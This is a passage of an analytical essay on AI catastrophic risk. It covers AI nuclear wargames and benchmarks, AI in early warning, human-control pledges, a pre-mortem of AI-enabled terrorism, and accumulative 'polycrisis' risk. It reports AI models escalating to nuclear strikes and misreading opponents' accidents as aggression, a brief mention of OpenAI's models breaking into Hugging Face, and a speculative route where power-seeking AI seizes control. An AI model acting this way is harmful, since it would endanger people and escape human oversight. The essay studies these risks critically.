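Payne added accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. Any move at rung 125 or higher had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. An accident raised the move by one to three rungs. Payne disclosed the accident to the model that had made the move, but gave its opponent only the result.

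Small risks of this kind add up quickly. If each nuclear-level move has a 10% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in ten moves is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That chance is 40% if the risk per move is 5%, and 80% if the risk is 15%. In the tournament, 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident, and accidents affected 46 turns.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them through accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen rung 950 in one and 725 in the other, but the accident rule raised both moves to 1000. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side was told that its opponent was preparing to strike first.

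Two objections in the forum post are that accidents could only make a move more aggressive, and that Payne includes them in the totals for each model. The second objection is right, because a measure of a model's judgement should use the move the model chose. Payne says clearly that GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war, but also writes that it "proved willing to reach 1000".

Luck also affected the comparison between models. Suppose Claude chose rung 850 nine times, each time with a 10% risk of an accident that was equally likely to raise the rung by one, two or three. Since a rise of two or three rungs would have meant all-out war, the chance of at least one such war would have been about 46%. Claude never chose to attack cities, but its record of no all-out wars was partly due to luck.

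The rule is also one-sided, because in real accidents orders can fail to arrive and weapons can fail to work. Still, accidental escalation matters most for this pathway, and the models handled it badly. None of them ever told an opponent that a move had been unintended, although the game prompted them to consider it. They also interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. This may be Payne's most useful result, because developers could try to correct this specific failure and test the models again.

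### Three explanations for the escalation

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models. GPT-5.2's restraint may come from a stage of training in which human raters reward the answers they prefer. Payne suggests this training sets a high threshold for violence, which a model can still cross when it faces certain defeat. OpenAI has not published enough about the training for outsiders to confirm this.

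Panda, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, suspect that the models' behavior in these simulations comes from the texts they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, while relatively few authors have written about how to end a limited nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn the threats without the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie do not test it.

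Dustin League and William Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, suspect that the design of Payne's game affected its results. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let AI players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times and changed more than one feature of Payne's design, so they do not claim to have found the cause.

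Payne anticipates part of this criticism. He argues that the instructions did not dictate the results, because the models behaved very differently in the same scenarios. That is a good answer to the claim that the models merely acted out the Cold War, but a scenario could push every model towards escalation and still leave large differences between them. The scoring can't be the whole explanation either, since GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself under the same rules without a nuclear strike.

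League and Dawson propose an experiment that could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would use one version of one model in one scenario, and vary only whether the players have a fixed goal and whether they choose from a list. A few hundred runs would be enough. The existing evidence supports the conclusion that some models escalate readily when the rules reward it, but until someone runs the experiment, the broader claim that AI models favour nuclear escalation is too strong.

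Panda and Reddie object on more basic grounds to how people use such results. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so researchers can learn something about the models from a game between them, but very little about how human leaders would behave. Payne partly agrees, and says that simulations can inform strategy only after researchers have compared them with human reasoning. The objection matters less for the advice pathway, where the model's behaviour is what researchers need to understand. League and Dawson similarly argue that teams of people and AI systems may soon make strategic decisions together.

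### The same questions, 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in August 2026, was a much larger test. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country that the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

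Nuclear options made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a rough comparison is possible. It made about 20 moves per game on average in Payne's study. If it had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each move, it would do so at least once in about 33% of games. It actually reached rung 450 or higher in 64%. Game length could therefore account for about half of the 64%, and the rest must come from other differences, such as the scoring, the deadlines, the accidents and an opponent that fights back.

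The benchmark also shows that models give inconsistent advice, which the 21 games could not show. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

The share of nuclear options also varied by country. Across all models, it was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real policy, since countries differ in what they say about using nuclear weapons. Sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about eight percentage points.

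*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a simple game and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A refusal in an ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse to take part in a military planning exercise.

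Multiple-choice questions are far simpler than a crisis. A real adviser could recommend a private message to the other side or ask for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time.

### Models compared with human experts

Nobody has yet shown that AI models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons under the same conditions. No people played Payne's game, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

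The closest comparison is an older study without nuclear options, *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in national security and divided them into 48 teams. The teams played advisers to the American president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait, in which a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulated teams in the same crisis.

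Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. Payne writes that this study found the models "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but the results are more mixed. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired on, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 agreed with the experts most often overall but was also the most confrontational model, so a model that often agrees with experts is not necessarily safe.

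The simulated discussions were much less realistic than the decisions. Lamparth and colleagues write that the imaginary team members kept up a "farcical harmony". Describing them all as pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what they did. Such a lack of disagreement is a serious weakness in an adviser, because one objection in a group of real experts can prevent a mistake.

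Lamparth and colleagues also cite research on early attempts by the US military to replace human players with computer models. The computers played more "rationally" and used nuclear weapons more often.

### Where AI could enter a real nuclear decision

RAND's judgement that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons depends on safeguards in command systems, but AI could influence a decision without access to launch controls. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes AI as a way to improve strategic warning, speed up decisions and make targeting more precise. It also warns of new weaknesses that could lead to an unintended nuclear war.

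An AI system used for early warning might classify signals from satellites and radar, and could mistake a harmless event for an attack. A language model used for advice might summarise intelligence or draft options for a leader. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that commanders under pressure will receive lists of options that leave out creative solutions. Automation bias, which may have contributed to the Minab strike, would make them less likely to look for missing options. Military planners might also use AI to help choose targets for conventional weapons, and an attack that hit part of an opponent's nuclear forces could provoke a nuclear response.

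AI could also make nuclear forces safer. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, if people keep control of critical decisions. Errors in a warning system are more dangerous than errors in maintenance software, which waste time and spare parts, because a president may have only minutes to discover the mistake.

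### What stopped two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles.

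On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He did not yet trust the system, doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and had no confirmation from ground radar. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning.

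The barrier to escalation was independent data in 1979 and mainly a person's reasons for doubt in 1983. AI could weaken both. A system that combined all sensor data into one assessment would make it harder to notice that the sensors disagreed, and a system that had been right for ten years would give a duty officer less reason to doubt it. Designers could avoid some of this by keeping the original data on a separate screen. AI could even strengthen the barrier if it were designed to look for conflicts between sensors.

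Petrov's decision does not prove that people will always stop a false alarm. The *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) from NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports dozens of close calls since 1945 but no accidental, unauthorised or mistaken launch. If there were 36 comparable close calls, and people failed to stop one in every 50 on average, there would still be a 48% chance of no such launch so far. The record therefore can't rule out a failure rate that would be far too high for nuclear weapons.

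### What states have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A human is "in the loop" if a person must select and approve the weapon's target, and "on the loop" if the weapon can act alone but a person can intervene.

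The promises differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover AI used for warning and advice. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which does not cover how the decision-maker gets information. India's statement of February 2026 also refers only to decisions. Russia says that human judgement plays a "decisive role", but opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them.

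The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line of communication on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

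A person approved the strike on the school in Minab, so requiring only that a human be "involved" is a low standard. Kimball, who writes for the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations, allow independent audits, and automatically block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Early agreement is unlikely because these measures would require rivals to reveal or verify details of their most secret systems.

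Kimball also urges states to abandon plans that call for prompt nuclear retaliation. A government could do this without inspecting anyone else's software or settling what counts as "meaningful" control. The change would give officers more time for the kind of check that exposed the 1979 false alarm, whether the error came from an AI model, a training scenario or sunlight on clouds.

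## A pre-mortem of the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack

In a pre-mortem, participants assume that a disaster has happened and work backwards to its causes, so that they can look for missing barriers while there is still time to add them. A wargame instead runs forward from a crisis, without a known ending.

On 15 October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues applied this idea to terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School. The paper covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

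*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that the researchers also propose steps and warn that companies must act now. The focus on institutions makes sense because a company or government can change its own decisions far more easily than what a terrorist wants.

### Developers, distributors and governments

A developer decides how thoroughly to test a model, which safeguards to add and whether to release it. Some of these decisions are irreversible, such as releasing an open-weight model.

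Hugging Face, the website that OpenAI's models broke into in July, distributes models made by others. It hosted 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian. They write that the independent developers of thousands of freely available models have had little incentive to add safeguards. If Hugging Face spent one working day examining each model, it would need nearly 1,500 people for a year. Its staff would have to choose which models to test, probably starting with the most capable, and could still miss a dangerous one that they had wrongly classed as weak.

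A government decides what the law requires of developers and distributors, whether sellers of synthetic genetic material must check their customers, and whether companies must report dangerous incidents quickly.

Mistakes are especially easy to miss when each institution relies on another. A developer might release a model with light safeguards because it expects distributors to vet what they host. A distributor might then host the model because the developer's safety report was reassuring, and a regulator might assume that two companies had each checked it, though neither had done so properly. Maven's users and Palantir left a similar gap before the Minab strike. A pre-mortem that includes developers, distributors and regulators is more likely to find such a gap than a review inside one company.

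### Klein's method

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the pre-mortem for ordinary projects. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a short meeting that takes place after a team has learned the plan and before it starts work:

1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. Everyone spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure.
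3. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they continue until the group has recorded them all.
4. The project manager goes through the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The method is meant to make criticism safe. A person who doubts a popular plan may keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal, but once the leader has declared the plan a failure, everyone's task is to explain why it failed. *The Pre-Mortem* (Klein, 2003) describes an earlier version in which the leader looks into an imaginary crystal ball. It shows a disaster so embarrassing that the team members are no longer speaking to each other, but it doesn't show the cause.

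Klein gives an example from a project to supply algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein's participants criticise a plan they control, and the person who can change it is in the room. The Belfer Center paper, by contrast, comes from university researchers, who can identify an AI company's mistakes but can't correct them. They are also freer to name those mistakes, since they don't work for the company.

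### What the 30% figure measured

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He says it found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". Consultants and managers have repeated the figure ever since.

Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and colleagues found people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the study does not support the word "correctly". A group that would normally list ten reasons would list 13 in a pre-mortem. The extra three might include the one that matters, or they might repeat the first ten in other words.

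Later experiments provide better support. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Assuming that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. This is evidence that a pre-mortem makes people less confident in a plan, which is useful if they were overconfident.

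Only one of the experiments that Collins describes tested whether people find the right risks. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add new technology to a torpedo, based on a real project with a known outcome. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to list the risks, using either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming, and a panel scored the results. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at spotting the unexpected problems that had occurred in the original project. The result is encouraging, but the experiment needs repeating because it had only about 20 teams.

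*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) summarises experiments by Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems reduced overconfidence, but they also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who did a pre-mortem were no more likely than the others to take action to improve their results.

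The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, so the finding may not carry over to companies. If it does, an AI company that ran its own pre-mortem of a terrorist attack would tend to blame the terrorists' ingenuity or a competitor's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues guard against this by asking specifically about institutional mistakes, but someone who looks only for mistakes will tend to find them, even when every institution acted reasonably and the attackers got lucky.

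### What a scenario can add

The two scenarios in the Belfer Center paper are illustrative. Unlike a list of mistakes, a scenario can show how one mistake makes another more harmful. Readers can then examine each step and ask which decision would have stopped the sequence.

A pre-mortem assumes that an attack has happened, so it can't show that one is likely. Readers may still treat it as evidence, because psychologists have found that people who explain how an imagined outcome could come about tend to judge it more probable afterwards. In one set of experiments, the bias shrank when people also had to explain a second, plausible outcome. A second attack scenario may therefore keep readers from fixating on a single route. To help them judge whether an attack will happen, it would be better to add an equally detailed scenario in which someone tries and fails.

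Governments have another reason to be careful with pre-mortems. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that news of one may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to water a plan down or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They held their own pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. This protects candour, but nobody can later check whether the group was right. Publishing a pre-mortem lets outsiders score its predictions, at the expense of some candour, especially about biological and chemical weapons, where details could help an attacker.

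### What terrorists have done with AI so far

Terrorists' best-documented use of AI is propaganda. The Islamic State's branch in Khorasan has reportedly run AI training courses for its propagandists since 2023, and produced fake news bulletins after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. An al-Qaeda affiliate has offered AI workshops. CSIS lists these cases but cautions that propaganda that is easier to produce is not necessarily more persuasive, since most people who see extremist material reject it.

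There are also several reported cases of AI use in attacks, some of which Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, collects in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026). Police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. A school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026. Islamic State members have asked AI systems for help with home-made bombs, and a study of Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, found that its members use AI to plan attacks and solve problems with weapons. Indian investigators allege in their charges that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making explosives.

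Antonia Juelich, who co-wrote the Belfer paper, reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and day-to-day operations, and expects other groups to follow.

None of these cases was a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. The Las Vegas bomber was the only person who died in that case. The cases also don't show how much AI added to what people could have done without it. The man in Delhi allegedly used YouTube as well, so an investigator would need to know what he could have built with YouTube alone.

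### Three stages of evidence

Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, offer a way to sort such evidence. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the question of whether people will misuse an AI system into three stages:

- **Plausibility.** Can the system do the harmful task at all? Experts test this by trying to make it do so, often before release. If they fail, the system may still be capable, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have worked.
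- **Performance.** How well does it do the task, how reliably and at what cost, compared with the other tools people have? Researchers use standard tests and experiments, whose results may not carry over to real life.
- **Observed use.** Do people actually use it this way? Companies can monitor their own systems, and journalists and investigators can look for other cases. Misusers try to hide, so some cases will stay unknown.

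"Plausibility" means something narrower here than it does for a pathway. An AI system passes the first stage if it can help with one step of an attack, even if every other step is infeasible.

For the third stage, Goldstein and Sastry recommend asking who used the system, what exactly they used it for and how often. The answers can be surprising. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat came instead from criminals, who used encryption to hide.

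| Use of AI by terrorists | Plausibility | Performance | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Shown | Cheaper and faster, but little evidence that it wins more recruits | Several groups |
| Attacks with guns or explosives | Shown | Little public evidence of uplift | Several reported cases |
| Biological attacks | Shown for parts of the work | No significant gain in novices' complete success in the 2025 trial; newer models may do better | No known attack |
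| Destructive cyberattacks | Shown | Strong results on simulated networks without active defenders | No confirmed attack by a terrorist group |

CSIS suggests that AI could greatly reduce the time needed to design dangerous substances for chemical attacks. This claim applies only to the first stage, not to the difficulty of making and using the substances.

The argument is hard to settle because each side can fairly accuse the other of skipping a stage. As the table shows, people who fear biological and cyber attacks have their best evidence at the first two stages, while those who fear conventional attacks have theirs at the first and third.

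### The case that terrorists will change slowly

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A terrorist group that fails can lose its members, hiding places and supporters, so it has good reason to use cheap and reliable weapons. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade. Attacks often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and a chatbot can't give attackers nerve or a trusted organisation. CSIS therefore predicts a modest rise in the competence of individuals and small groups.

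The record so far fits this view. Broekaret and Clarke note that analysts have warned about terrorists' use of AI since at least 2018, and that the most feared attacks remain hypothetical. But the absence of an attack is weak evidence about rare events. Four years without an AI-assisted epidemic would be 99% likely if the annual chance of one were 0.3%, and still 94% likely if the chance were five times as high, so four such years are almost no help in deciding which figure is right.

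Tactically conservative groups can also change quickly once a technology is cheap. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that Mexican drug cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The cartels are criminals rather than terrorists, and human skill spread among them without help from AI. Still, a security service that had looked only at the 2020 figure would have been badly unprepared for 2023.

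*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calculates the expected harm from terrorism as number of attempts × chance of success × severity, a shorter version of SaferAI's formula for cyberattacks. AI advice could lead to more attempts, because more people would feel able to carry out an attack, and could raise the chance of success by improving their plans. The paper predicts less change in severity, because AI does little to remove the practical barriers to an attack. This matches the CSIS forecast for ordinary terrorism. The prediction would not hold for a virus that spreads from person to person, because a single successful attack could be enormously severe without further help from AI.

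CSIS also makes an exception to its argument for cults and individuals who simply want mass death. Groups with political aims don't want to kill their supporters, but these actors have no such restraint. They are rare, so an average over all terrorist groups is weak evidence about them.

### The case for watching conventional attacks

Brobst thinks AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and neglected guns and explosives, which terrorists already use to kill thousands of people every year. In 2015, terrorists killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and 130 in Paris. Brobst attributes the difference in deaths largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

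That comparison overstates what AI can do. The Paris attackers were a coordinated group, some of whom had fought in Syria, while two people carried out the San Bernardino attack. No chatbot could have given those two more attackers or combat experience. Brobst has a stronger case in asking companies to hire experts on conventional terrorism, work with the police to identify dangerous accounts and strengthen safeguards for questions about weapons. These measures address the kind of misuse already observed.

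Conventional attacks, however, are unlikely to cause a large-scale crisis. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, and it would take almost 600 attacks of that size to kill 100,000. Expected deaths are weaker evidence that conventional attacks are the smaller danger. If conventional terrorism kills 6,000 people a year, AI would have to double that toll to cause as many extra deaths as Righetti's reviewers expected from lone-wolf biological attacks. But their estimate assumed that AI could give science graduates real laboratory skill, which nobody has yet demonstrated. A company could reasonably work to prevent both kinds of attack and put more effort into biological ones, which are a larger but less certain danger.

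The response to a conventional attack could also lead to a crisis. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2021 that the wars that followed had killed about 900,000 people and would cost the United States about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans. Those totals far exceed the threshold for a large-scale crisis. They resulted from government decisions, including the decision to invade Iraq. Leaders justified that invasion partly by the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of them.

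Both sides of the debate over AI risk now cite the September 11 attacks. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) applies the official inquiry's criticism of a "failure of imagination" to new technology. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that fears of high-tech catastrophe helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that fears of AI catastrophe repeat the mistake.

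The attacks partly support both views. The hijackers combined two familiar methods, hijacking and suicide attacks, in a new way. More imagination would have helped, but only if officials had applied it to ordinary aeroplanes. A pre-mortem limited to cyber, biological and chemical attacks leaves out today's closest equivalent, AI help with weapons that terrorists already use.

### How to tell whether the predictions were right

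Predictions about how the first major attack may occur are neither right nor wrong unless one happens. If the chance of a qualifying attack is 10% a year, there is a 59% chance that none will happen in the next five years and that the predictions will still be untested at the end of 2031. Only a prediction with a deadline could be proven wrong without an attack.

People also have to agree on which attack counts as the first. The Las Vegas bombing doesn't qualify because it wasn't a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The Binance theft was an enormous cyberattack that involved an AI tool, but the thieves wanted money. Other cases would be harder to classify, such as a cyberattack by a group with secret state backing, or a chemical attack by someone who had asked a chatbot two general questions. Unless a definition settles such cases in advance, supporters and critics will each choose the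 event that suits them.

Predictions about institutions also differ in the records needed to check them. The examples below are invented for illustration.

| Prediction | When people could check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A major attack will happen by the end of 2028 | January 2029 | No attack that meets the agreed definition |
| The attackers will use an open-weight model | After investigators examine their devices, perhaps months later | Records showing that they used only a company's online service |
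| The developer will have known of the weakness before release | After an inquiry or a court obtains internal documents, perhaps years later | Test reports that looked for the weakness and did not find it |
| No law will have required the distributor to check the model | As soon as the model and distributor are known | A law already in force |

Missing records would bias the results. A company that runs a chatbot can search its own logs, but an open-weight model on an attacker's laptop may leave no trace that anyone finds. Investigators would therefore identify misuse of online services more often than misuse of open-weight models, and a correct prediction about open-weight models could look wrong.

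Getting most of the nine predictions right could still mean little. If each had a 50% chance of coming true, seven or more would be right only 9% of the time. If each had a 90% chance, seven or more would be right 95% of the time, and the high score would reflect cautious predictions rather than insight. Attaching a probability to each prediction would let readers distinguish between these cases. Even then, because all nine concern a single event, one unusual fact about it could decide several of them at once.

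Before a major attack happens, researchers can learn from foiled plots and smaller attacks which AI systems terrorists choose, who uses them and how often. If the next twenty known plots all involved popular chatbots and ordinary explosives, a prediction about specialised models and biological weapons would look weaker, though it could still come true.

This kind of learning depends on disclosure. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach three months late, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab nine months after the strike. After a terrorist attack, a developer facing lawsuits and a government facing blame would have even stronger reasons to withhold records showing who made which mistake. Lawmakers could decide before any attack which test reports, usage logs and warnings an independent inquiry would receive, and how soon it would have to publish its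 findings.

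## Chains of smaller harms that add up to a catastrophe

Some philosophers and AI researchers have described catastrophes that build up from many smaller harms rather than from a single event such as a terrorist attack. In these accounts, AI causes harms such as fraud, unemployment and power cuts, which a society could survive one at a time but not together. Supporting this claim requires evidence both that AI causes each harm and that the harms make one another worse.

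### The polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that aggravate one another. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the argument into three premises:

- Harms: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- Interaction: together, these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- Catastrophe: the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

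Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve more study, and compares this analysis to NASA's studies of how a space mission could fail. Bales looks only at what could go wrong, and sets aside the possibility that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers.

Bales's model starts from a fairly ordinary future in which no single actor dominates the world at first, people can keep up with the pace of change if they use AI tools, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. Someone who finds stories about all-powerful machines absurd could still accept these assumptions.

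The premise about harms is the easiest to defend. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to weapons, accidents, lower wages or higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The premise can hold even if some of these never happen, and AI-assisted bank thefts and the Minab strike suggest that some have begun.

Two harms can do more damage together than separately if they strain the same resource. Suppose a city has 100 spare hospital beds, and a cyberattack on its water supply and an accident at a factory would each put 80 people in hospital. If the two happen months apart, everyone gets a bed. If they happen in the same week, 60 people go without, even though neither event is any worse, because the first leaves only 20 beds for the second.

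Bales generalises this idea. Some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with the others, and AI could bring this about in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and patience. COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which would give them less reason to fix the problems.
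- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problems are.

Bales describes three routes from there to an existential catastrophe, and calls all of them speculative. First, a few people, companies or states could gain so much power that nobody could ever remove them. Second, competition could push every organisation to hand its decisions to AI systems, because any that refused would lose to its rivals. Those systems might pursue measurable targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing. Third, AI systems that sought power for themselves could seize it more easily in a divided and exhausted society.

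The catastrophe premise is the weakest of the three. The interaction premise depends on governments losing capacity, but a permanent dictatorship needs an extremely capable government. Bales notices this tension and suggests that some states could weaken while others grew stronger, or that coup leaders could seize weak states and then build strong ones. Either could happen, but each adds another uncertain step to the chain.

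### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event ends or permanently cripples humanity, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
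|---|---|---|
| Where the trouble starts | One superintelligent AI | Many ordinary AI systems |
| How it spreads | Everywhere at once, through systems the AI can reach | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| How it becomes catastrophic | It accelerates in one direction | Disruptions build up and society loses its ability to correct them |

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The already unstable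 markets crash, people riot, and distrust hampers every attempt to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the scenario's trigger is far too large to illustrate this. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a large-scale crisis in any society. A fairer illustration would compare the effects of the same attack on two versions of 2040, one worn down by AI and one healthy. If both collapsed, the years of accumulated harm would have added little to the effect of the attack.

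The scenario also leaves out how the blackout would interrupt other harms. Data centres, phones and trading systems need electricity, so a long power cut would stop much of the automated trading and online manipulation.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But those connections also help people respond to a crisis. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks of the first reports, and regulators authorised vaccines before the end of 2020. The pandemic is good evidence that a local problem can quickly become global, but not that the damage would be permanent.

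The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* quotes a passage in which Kasirzadeh sees "no inherent reason" to think accumulative risk is less likely than decisive risk, and adds that the hypothesis needs more support. That is fair, since nobody has good estimates of how likely either is.

The distinction is more useful for deciding who should monitor the risks. Kasirzadeh would handle decisive risk with central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, supports the second idea. It draws on meetings about biosecurity, cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and military AI, where a common theme was that the risk comes from interactions between fields. A regulator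 who watches only one field could miss those interactions.

### An extinction that nobody intends

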